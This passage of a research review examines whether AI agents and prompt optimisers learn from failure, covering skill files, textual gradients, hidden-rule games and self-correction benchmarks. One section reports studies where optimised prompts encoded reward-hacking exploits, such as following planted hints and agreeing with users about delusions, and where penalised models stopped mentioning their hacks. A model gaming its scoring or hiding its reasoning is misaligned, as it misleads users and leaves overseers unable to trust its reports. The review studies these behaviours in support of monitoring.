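| Human-written | Qwen3.5-122B | 21.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Human-written | Qwen3.5-35B | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Model's draft | Qwen3.5-122B | 14.0 | 32.3 | 23.1 |
| Model's draft | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.3 | 30.8 | 16.9 |

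In the first two rows, lessons from spreadsheet tasks helped mainly with spreadsheet tasks, as expected. In the last two, they helped far more with the table questions. The likely reason is that the human-written file had already raised the model from 21.5% to 74.7% on WikiTableQuestions, while the model's own draft left it at 23.7%, with much more to learn. The gaps in what the agent knows seem to matter at least as much as how similar the tasks are. The experts' files in SkillsBench fit this pattern. They added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, where models already know most of the standard methods.

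Other evidence on similarity is limited. In robot experiments, *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) found that a skill file from one task saved time on another for both agents tested, but raised first-try success for only some agents. *CrossEnv* (2026), which trained the model's weights instead of writing lessons, found that gains weren't consistently larger on tasks more similar to the training tasks.

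The court form also shows that similarity can mislead. The two forms looked alike to the system, and the file's advice on handling PDF documents was right for both. But they differed in one convention about empty boxes, and that difference turned four successes into five failures. A lesson applies to a new task if the task shares the feature that made the lesson true, and a general measure of similarity may miss that feature.

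### Quality of the feedback

The most useful comparison here is between SkillEvolver and an adapted version of Anthropic's skill-creator, a standard procedure for writing skill files. Both had the same practice tasks and ran trials, but the adapted skill-creator used language models to grade its trials. SkillEvolver used the practice task's actual test results and fresh agents' attempts to use each file. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 29.9% without a file, 33.9% with the skill-creator's files and 56.9% with SkillEvolver's. The two methods differ in other ways, so better feedback may explain only part of the gap.

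A cleaner comparison is between SkillEvolver's first and second rounds. Success was 48.2% after the first round. The second round, which drew on agents' mistakes with the first version of the file, raised it by 8.7 points. In one case the first file contained the right method, but its description didn't lead agents to open it, a problem that the original failures could not have revealed. After the system rewrote the description, agents began using the file, and success rose from zero to five out of five.

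Feedback also has to contain something to learn from. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that writes skill files from a teacher agent's checked records. On one benchmark, the files added 11.0 to 18.2 points on tasks the teacher had solved. On another, they added only 0.6 points on 30 tasks the teacher had never solved, and none of the files drew on records of those tasks. The main experiments weren't designed to measure transfer, but they show the same limit as the 28 tasks for which Lin and colleagues' agent had no file.

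### Strength of the reflector

In the Trace2Skill table, the larger model's lessons led to bigger gains in all six comparisons. This matches the earlier finding with D-Skill, where Claude Sonnet 5 wrote better files for a small model than the small model wrote for itself. But in Trace2Skill each model learned from its own attempts, so the larger model may have had better records to read, as well as being better at reading them.

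The advantage didn't always hold when the smaller model used the files. Starting from the human-written file, the smaller model gained 42.2 points on WikiTableQuestions with its own lessons and only 6.6 with the larger model's. The human-written file had worked well for the larger model but had lowered the smaller model's score from 13.3% to 9.0%, so the smaller model may have needed corrections that the larger one had no reason to make. A strong model that writes lessons from only its own attempts can miss what a weaker model finds difficult.

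A reflector's ability also affects how much evidence it can use. Advice from many failed trips helped SAMULE's agents more than reflection on a single one. But Shalev and colleagues' untrained reflector did worse when it was given five attempts instead of three on five of the six task types. They suggest that five attempts at once were too much for a model of that size. After training, the reflector did better with five than with three on half of the task types.

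## Whether the gain comes from the failure or from general advice

A lesson can help on new invoices even if the reflector took nothing from the Milan failure and only recalled common advice about dates. Most experiments on new tasks, including those of Shalev and colleagues, compare an agent with a lesson to one without, so they can't show whether a gain came from the failure or from recalled advice.

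An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing what the reflector reads and keeping everything else the same:

| What the reflector reads | What it means if the new prompt helps just as much |
|---|---|
| The attempt and a false answer | The correct answer wasn't needed |
| The attempt and no answer | No answer was needed |
| Only the current prompt, with a request to improve it | The attempt wasn't needed either |

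For the Milan invoice, the false answer might be "2026-09-17". A reflector that relied on it would write useless advice about dates, and the agent would do worse on later invoices. But if the reflector still wrote "check whether the day or the month comes first", it would have taken only the topic from the bookkeeper's entry.

### The textual gradient

The fullest set of these controls comes from a study of textual gradients, the idea behind the prompt optimisers ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024). In ordinary gradient descent, a number called the loss measures how wrong a model's output is. Gradient descent uses the chain rule to work backwards from the loss to the output and then to the weights.

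In the textual version, a prompt $\theta$ takes the place of the weights. The model answers a question $x$ with $\hat y$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a piece of text, usually one that puts $\hat y$ next to the correct answer $y$. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describe three requests to a language model:

1. Explain how the answer should change, given the evaluation. This corresponds to $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\hat y$.
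2. Explain how the prompt should change so that answers improve in that way. This corresponds to the chain rule, $\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\theta}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat y}$.
3. Rewrite the prompt using that explanation. This corresponds to the update $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}$, although nothing in the text plays the part of $\alpha$, the size of the step.

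For the Milan invoice, the first request might produce "the date should be 2026-04-03, because the day comes first". The second might produce "the prompt should mention the supplier's country", and the third might produce a prompt that mentions the country.

In numerical training, a wrong loss pushes the weights in the wrong direction, and long training on a small set of examples lets the model memorise them. If written feedback worked the same way, false answers should make the prompt worse, and long training should raise scores on the training questions well above scores on new ones.

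### False answers, missing answers and no data

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to answer three sets of reasoning problems and to improve the prompt. GPQA Diamond contains 198 expert-level science questions. In Web of Lies, the model reads statements such as "Alice says that Bob is lying" and has to work out who is telling the truth. In Multistep Arithmetic, it has to apply invented mathematical operators.

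Each run had ten steps, with three training questions per step. In unvalidated runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In validated runs, the model wrote three new prompts at each step, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on 50 other questions. The researchers did 30 unvalidated runs per setting but only five validated ones, which use far more tokens.

For the false answers, they took the next option in the list on GPQA, made up a random answer on Web of Lies, and added a random number between −10 and 10 on Multistep Arithmetic. The main comparisons came out as follows:

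| Comparison | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers against correct ones | No significant loss | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| No answers against correct ones | No significant loss | Worse in unvalidated runs | No significant loss |
| "Improve this prompt", with no data, against the original prompt | Better | No gain | Better |
| Textual gradient against "improve this prompt" | Unclear | Better in unvalidated runs | Better |

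The first row covers 12 comparisons, run with or without validation and with either the three requests or a single request to rewrite the prompt. None showed a significant loss from false answers. The three requests did better than the single request only in the unvalidated runs on Web of Lies.

Asking for a better prompt without showing any questions helped on two of the three datasets. Rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning helped on none, so the gain came from added advice rather than new wording. On Web of Lies, asking for a better prompt seems to have hurt performance in the unvalidated runs, since a one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.9995. The last GPQA result is unclear. The paper doesn't count it as a difference, but its full list of p-values gives 0.0045 for the unvalidated runs, below the threshold of 0.025.

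In each of five runs per dataset, Melcer and colleagues went through the 30 training questions ten times, but scores on those questions ended up about where they had been after the first pass. The system also didn't learn to give the false answers when it trained on them. This is most surprising on GPQA, where the false answer was always one option below the correct one in the list. A reflector could have noticed this by comparing the false answers with its own.

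### How much the controls rule out

Melcer and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly improve prompts by adding general instructions, such as to use a particular answer format, reason step by step, or keep the answer short enough to finish. They think the prompt rarely includes insights from a particular question.

The results support the first part of this better than the second. A reflector given a false answer still reads the question and the model's attempt. On Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, reading such examples led to better prompts than a bare request for improvement, so the examples helped even if the correct answers weren't essential. Claude may also have recognised some false answers and ignored them.

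A false answer can still lead to the right lesson. On Web of Lies, the model often gave up and answered "unknown" for all three people it was asked about. A random answer would nearly always differ from that, as the correct one usually does, so either could lead the reflector to advise trying harder. Without an answer to compare against, the reflector might not identify giving up as a mistake. This would explain why removing the answers hurt performance on this dataset but falsifying them did not.

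We can also conclude very little from the validated comparisons. If false answers had lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, each unvalidated test would have had a 79% chance of detecting it and each validated test a 12% chance. Even the unvalidated tests would have missed an effect half that size about three times in four. Melcer and colleagues add that they used one model and one implementation, that results varied a lot between runs, and that they tested no coding or tool-use tasks. Their findings may therefore not apply to agents that work over many steps.

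The evidence from a newer experiment is mixed. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared reflectors that read different examples, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B for both roles. On held-out questions from five datasets, the average gain was 8.0 points when the reflector read only failures and 1.4 points when it read no examples. The gain without examples rose to 4.5 points when the system also tested the prompts on a few questions and kept the better ones.

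Failures came out ahead because of one dataset, LiveBench-Math, where they added 33.7 points and the tested prompts without examples added 12.2. On the other four datasets, failures added an average of 1.5 points and the prompts without examples added 2.5. Some of the gain on LiveBench-Math might still be due to general advice, because any answer cut off by the length limit was scored as wrong, and a prompt could help by making answers shorter. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per dataset, so these differences are uncertain.

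### The rule against "unknown"

Melcer and colleagues examined what a successful prompt contained by tracing the history of one that did especially well on Web of Lies. It came from a run in which a second model, the critic, scored each answer from 0 to 100 without access to the correct answer. The run used the correct answers only to improve the critic's prompt.

One puzzle asked whether Raymond, Murphy and Sima were telling the truth, and the model answered "unknown" for all three. The critic scored this zero and wrongly asserted that all three were truthful, although the puzzle didn't contain enough information to settle one of the cases. In the next request, this mistake became a general claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the reflector added the claim to the prompt. Two rounds later, the prompt included instructions to "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely" and to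 treat any temptation to do so as a sign to dig deeper.

The final prompt had eight sections. The researchers tested it with each section removed and then tested each section alone, and found that the section about "unknown" affected accuracy. Its rule against answering "unknown" worked because that was rarely the right answer in this dataset and the model gave it far too often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers "unknown" on 40 of 100 puzzles and is right on ten of them. The rule loses those ten, but if more effort solves half of the other 30, the model gains 15, for a net gain of five.

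Some reflectors had access to the correct answers, which included "unknown" for some puzzles. These reflectors usually wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches first. The model followed this advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower than it did with a prompt that made a false statement about the puzzles.

The rule did respond to a real pattern in the failures, the model's habit of giving up. A critique can therefore describe the agent correctly but still be wrong about the task, and a test score can't show whether it is right about both. The rule would hurt performance on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was often correct. Melcer and colleagues picked this prompt for its high score, so it doesn't show how often such rules arise.

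*Hippo* (2026) describes a similar rule that failed. A web agent had to find code repositories that a user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars, and the reference answer was "N/A". The lesson writer could see that answer and advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent read this lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although suitable repositories existed. A later version hid the reference answer from the writer and filtered out lucky successes. Its lesson explained how to sort the list by stars and check the numbers, and every attempt then succeeded. Because that version made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one fixed the problem.

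Validation can make lucky discoveries like the "unknown" rule more likely. In further runs on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from validating a single new prompt at each step, but a clear benefit from choosing the best of five. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from rejecting bad ones.

### Facts that general advice can't supply

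Logic puzzles and science questions are a poor test of learning from failure because a strong model can already give good advice about them. A better test depends on a fact the model can't have learned beforehand, such as that a supplier numbers its months from April. A lesson that contains this fact must have drawn on the supplier's invoices or their corrections.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games built around such facts. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. Agents play each game five or ten times and have to discover the rules from what happens. The table shows how much the average score rose between the first few plays and the last few, on a normalised scale.

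| What the agent keeps between games | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | −5.1 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Complete records of earlier games | 16.9 | 11.4 |

Agents improved only if they kept something from earlier games, which is good evidence that they learned from experience. The evidence that written critique itself helped is weaker, because complete records worked about as well as lessons. Some of the lessons' benefit could also have come from general advice, such as changing one thing at a time. Giving agents lessons from a different game would have tested this.

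In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one round to the next while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues used these to compare models running in the coding agent OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per round when the details changed and by 4.1 when they didn't. The corresponding gains for Claude Sonnet 5 were 2.2 and 4.9 points. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, but Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

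Hidden rules also reveal when a lesson is too broad. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, a system rewrote the agent's prompt after each round. When one combination failed, the system added a rule against many others that the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) applies hidden rules to software tools by giving them meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", so an agent has to find out what each one does.

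### Shuffled failures and bad luck

Another approach is to keep the records of failure but scramble their content. When Lee and colleagues shuffled explanations between molecules, the explanations no longer helped. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, ran a similar test on agents that improve by rewriting their own code and instructions. Their system records each change and whether it raised or lowered the score, then shows these records to later agents. On 225 coding tasks, accuracy was 45% with true records of failures, 38% with shuffled records of the same length, and 28% with no shared records.

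The seven-point gap between true and shuffled failures suggests that the content of the failures mattered. But the agents could also switch to a different model partway through a run, and the full system scored only 34% when they kept the original one. Switching made a bigger difference than the seven-point gap, which may itself partly reflect how often agents switched.

Extra text in the prompt doesn't seem to help in itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026) put a passage about dumplings and a sleeping cat before coding tasks, in the place where an agent would normally find notes on earlier work. Success rates for three models were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no notes, differences small enough to be due to chance.

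*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson reflects a failure even when there is nothing to learn from that failure. In 256 invented office tasks, an agent could choose between two tools, and a log of hundreds of earlier runs showed which was more reliable. In one scripted run, the agent picked the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log, and chose a tool for the next run.

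Across 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given a lesson written after the better tool had failed. The rate was 0.4% with an irrelevant note, and the same with a lesson written after the better tool had succeeded. Recalled advice can't explain the difference between the two lessons, because the task and the log were identical and only the outcome had changed. The lessons written after a failure clearly depended on it, but they were misleading.

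The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent of each other. Changing the instructions for writing lessons also helped. Telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand reduced the worse tool's share to 7.5%. The share fell to 3.1% when the model received the same instructions after successes and failures and could reply that nothing needed to change. A reflector that must write a lesson after every failed invoice will likewise sometimes invent a rule for a failure that was just bad luck.

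### What the text of a lesson reveals

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) examines whether reading an optimised prompt would reveal that an agent had learned something undesirable. It focuses on reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the designers wanted.

They built three tasks with such flaws. In the first, half of a set of multiple-choice questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and the model scored only if it followed the hint. In the second, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the model earned reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI but for giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. In the third, the model had to link words through common phrases and criticise its own work, but honest criticism made the grader more likely to mark the phrases as invalid.

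The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on these tasks with reinforcement learning and, separately, used GEPA to write prompts for the untrained model. For each response that exploited a flaw, another model looked for a statement of the exploit in the GEPA prompt or, for the trained model, in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Among models that exploited the flaws often, the prompts stated the exploit more consistently than the chains of thought did on all three tasks. The prompts usually described it in detail, while the chains of thought tended to mention it only in passing.

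The prompts also contained facts about the scoring that ordinary good advice would not include, such as that agreeing with trusting users raised the score. In Melcer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the system never learned to give false answers. But the hints were visible in Biddulph and Carroll's questions, and they used stronger models to write the prompts. In most runs, they also told those models to look for exploits, because the models had seemed reluctant to suggest them. In runs without that instruction, the prompts still appeared easier to monitor than the reasoning.

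The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. For complicated exploits in code, they expect reasoning to be about as revealing as prompts. A prompt may also leave out bad behaviour that the model already shows. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised its work whatever the prompt said, so an instruction not to do so was unnecessary.

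After being told which exploit to look for, a language model removed the offending instructions from the prompts. Exploitation then fell, and performance on the intended task rose. But the prompts matched reinforcement learning's scores on only one of the three tasks, so they may not reveal everything the model would have learned from training.

### Which part of a lesson works

Reading a rule doesn't show whether it has any effect. Biddulph and Carroll removed sections from their prompts and found that many instructions could be deleted without lowering the score. In rare cases, a prompt encouraged an exploit indirectly, so deleting the explicit description of the exploit may not prevent it.

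A more reliable method is to remove one rule and see what changes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) did this with agents that keep notes on how to build towers and use objects. One agent had wrongly noted that it must throw blocks onto a tower instead of placing them. Deleting that note led to taller towers. Deleting a correct note about how to break rocks made another agent worse at building.

Testing lessons one at a time is slow when there are many. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) grouped related lessons and randomly included or left out each group on every practice task. They estimated each group's effect from the difference in success with and without it. Average success was 66.9% with the lessons chosen using these estimates and 55.5% with all of them. The agent was a poor judge of its own lessons. When it chose which to keep, success was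 53.8%, slightly below the 54.1% it achieved with no lessons.

Text can also become less informative if training penalises what it reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports this effect in a small training run where the reward process could see the model's reasoning and penalised signs of shortcuts. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reward process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before.

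Biddulph and Carroll avoided this pressure by deleting exploits only after GEPA had finished. If a company instead filtered during the search, rejecting any prompt that mentioned an exploit, it could end up selecting prompts that encourage the exploit in less obvious words.

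## What self-critique can and cannot do without outside information

Unlike an optimiser that searches for better prompts, an agent processing a new invoice often has no scores to compare, because the bookkeeper hasn't made an entry yet and no test exists. It can still reread its own work and look for mistakes. This self-critique is easy to do, but it helps only if the model can find and fix its errors without being told about them.

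### Noticing, locating and fixing an error

To correct the Milan date by itself, the agent would have to notice that "2026-03-04" might be wrong, trace the error to reading the 3 as the month, and work out that the date is 3 April. It could fail at any of these steps. If it suspected the date but blamed the year, it would change a part that was correct.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately in three older models on 500 school word problems. The table covers only the problems each model got wrong. For the last column, the prompt included the model's own guess at which step had failed.

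| Model | Errors | Noticed | Fixed | Fixed with its own guess at the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku noticed few of its errors but fixed more of them than GPT-3.5 did. This is probably because, when asked to check its solution, it solved the problem again, which can remove an error the model never found. The scores for noticing errors are also hard to interpret because the models judged only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

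Guessing the faulty step made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worse at fixing errors, perhaps because a wrong guess drew attention away from the real mistake. DeepSeek-Chat did better with the guess, but only by three problems.

A more careful procedure can do better. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which the model judges its answer, looks for the step that went wrong and starts again from there. The models judged their own answers correctly 70 to 87% of the time, and the loop fixed more answers than it broke. With each round, though, the models got worse at recognising the correct answers that remained, perhaps partly because answers that are easily recognised as correct leave the loop early.

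### Stopping when the answer is right

Some of the early enthusiasm for self-correction came from experiments with a hidden advantage, in which the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared this setup with one in which the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds on GSM8K's word problems and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

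| Model and test | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If an answer key stops the model once its answer is correct, accuracy can't fall. It can rise even if the model doesn't understand its mistakes. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing randomly twice more among the untried options would fix half of the errors. This would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key. Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA also relied on an answer key.

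When asked to review its answers without access to the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed many correct answers on CommonsenseQA to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often sound relevant, so asking the model to look for problems makes it more likely to switch to one of them.

Another objection to earlier work is that self-correction uses several calls to a model, so a fair comparison should allow the same number of calls without self-correction. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

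The other objection is that a weak first prompt leaves easy gains for the revision. Self-Refine reported a large gain on writing text that includes a list of given words, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt. With a fuller first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. The exception was tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback, or after training on large amounts of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. They concluded that models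 can usually revise an answer when the feedback is good, but have trouble producing good feedback on their own work.

### Fixed answers and broken ones

Whether a loop raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it breaks, the change in accuracy is

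$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) applied this to 29 open models. Two results show how much the starting point matters. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
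| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it still gained 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers.

Zhang's first score is suspiciously low, however. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 81.6% on GSM8K questions without any revision. Something in Zhang's setup probably made the first answers worse, and much of the gain may have come from removing that problem.

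Across three tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Zhang tried five wordings of the revision request on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pressed the model to change its answer lowered it more.

In the benchmark from Tie and colleagues, averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised scores on GPQA's science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%, while Reflexion without outside tools lowered scores on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6%. The GPQA gain is doubtful because the first answers scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Those answers probably had some problem besides poor reasoning.

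Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more informative because they include separate rates for fixed and broken answers. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check its answer, answers them, and then revises. This fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. By the formula, a loop with these rates raises the model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below about 84%.

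### People and models take a second look

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revise their answers. Paid online workers and five models first answered each question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

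On MalAlgoQA, a four-choice mathematics test, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% after revision, a relative gain of 6.0%. The models' relative changes ranged from −1.8% to +0.6%. In another task, people and models guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a written film review. After revision, people's average squared error fell by 17.8%, while every model's error rose, by between 5.1% and 29.2%.

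The prompt caused part of the film result. It presented the earlier rating as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and had the model agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less often and the loss shrank but didn't disappear. People also had more room to improve, because their first ratings were less accurate than any model's. Their revised ratings were about as accurate as the models' revised ratings. It isn't clear whether the averages for people include some who revised another person's answer, which would have given them new information.

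A stricter test compared revision with answering again from scratch, over ten runs of each. On the mathematics test, four of the five models showed no significant difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when it revised. On a third task, about the order of events, revision raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8%, a statistically significant gain, although the paper's text reports no significant gains.

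An appendix reports results for two newer models on the mathematics test. Over five runs, revision lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Newer models can therefore also fail to improve, though GPT-5-mini had little room to gain. To stay at 96.8%, a model has to correct wrong answers at about 30 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

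The five older models had some ability to recognize their mistakes in mathematics, where they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. For film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. To test whether the models could fix known errors, the researchers told each one whether its first answer to the mathematics question was right. A model that then guessed at random among the other three options would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o matched random guessing. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only about 17%, so they must often have repeated the same wrong answer, as the solvers in *Feedback Friction* did.

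### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with a general argument that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the correct answer unless new information comes in from outside. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, one version of this is a theorem. Let $X$ be the task, $\theta$ the model's weights, $Y$ the correct answer, and $R$ everything the model has written so far, including its critiques. The model produces $R$ from $X$ and $\theta$, with some random choices that have nothing to do with $Y$. Therefore

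$$H(Y \mid X, \theta, R) = H(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows everything to the right of the bar. Suppose an invoice is dated "03/04/2026" and nothing else on it shows where the supplier is or how it writes dates. If March 4 and April 3 are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. It would still be one bit after the agent wrote ten critiques of its entry, because they would all come from the same page and the same weights. The supplier's address in the company's records could reduce it.

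But the equation describes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion the input allows, which models don't do. Suppose the second page of the invoice gives a delivery date of "27/03/2026". The 27 can't be a month, so the supplier puts the day first, and the uncertainty is zero before the agent starts. An agent that overlooked the second page could still enter the wrong date and then correct it on a second reading. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the agent would only be using information it already had.

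Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The question determines the answer, 83 × 97, so the uncertainty is again zero. Finding it by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking a guess takes one multiplication. If the model guesses 79 × 103, multiplying gives 8,137, which shows that the guess is wrong. The model can reach the right answer by guessing and checking, without outside help.

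The human results are also a problem for the argument. People improved when they revised their own answers and the models didn't, but neither received new information, so the theorem can't explain the difference. The experiment also doesn't measure Shannon's uncertainty directly. It reports an information gain of $\log_2(p_2/p_1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the model gives the correct answer before and after revision. A model that went from 50% to 80% by rereading the question would gain 0.68 bits on this measure without receiving any outside information. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure restates accuracy in different units.

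*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on SAT puzzles, in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one is easy because it only requires going through the list.

| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
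| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

On average, revision removed about 66% of the errors. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. But Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers to 17.9% of all the puzzles and didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones, which is hard to explain unless it was checking its answers. This is good evidence against a strong reading of the information argument.

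The gains were much less reliable where checking is about as hard as answering. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across the tasks in BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65). Two language models rated how easy the answers were to check, so this correlation is only a rough guide.

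### A second chance at writing test questions

A score can rise after self-critique even if the critique contributes little. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

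The models had to avoid questions already in published versions of the test. In half of the sessions they invented questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions that those versions hadn't used. Three language models judged the questions. At first, 59 of 256 (23%) were valid. After the models wrote themselves advice about the failed questions and replaced them, 44% were valid.

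This was not self-critique in the strict sense, because the researchers told the models which questions had failed. They also kept every valid question, so the score couldn't fall. If each failed question simply got another 23% chance, the expected result would be

$$0.23 + 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 0.41.$$

Another try would therefore account for most of the rise to 44%, but the two kinds of session differed. When the models invented questions, the share of valid ones rose from 17% to 28%, slightly less than the 31% expected from another try. When they looked for existing questions, it rose from 29% to 60%, well above the expected 49%. Knowing that a particular question had failed may have helped more in these searches, because the model could rule it out and look for another.

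The researchers also had the models replace failed questions without any written advice. This worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, a written explanation of the failure, did better on average.

The replacements often had the same faults as the originals. Of the 120 failures that the researchers sorted by type, 97 were followed by another failure of the same type. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads covering a lake, with the false claim that it wasn't in the published tests. When told that the riddle had failed, o4-mini defended the choice and submitted it again.

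Among all the failed replacements, 85.4% repeated the original type of fault, but 74.7% would have done so by chance because a few types were very common. The gap of about 11 points is still evidence that the critiques didn't reliably prevent the faults they described. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having another chance. That conclusion fits the invented questions better than the ones the models looked up.

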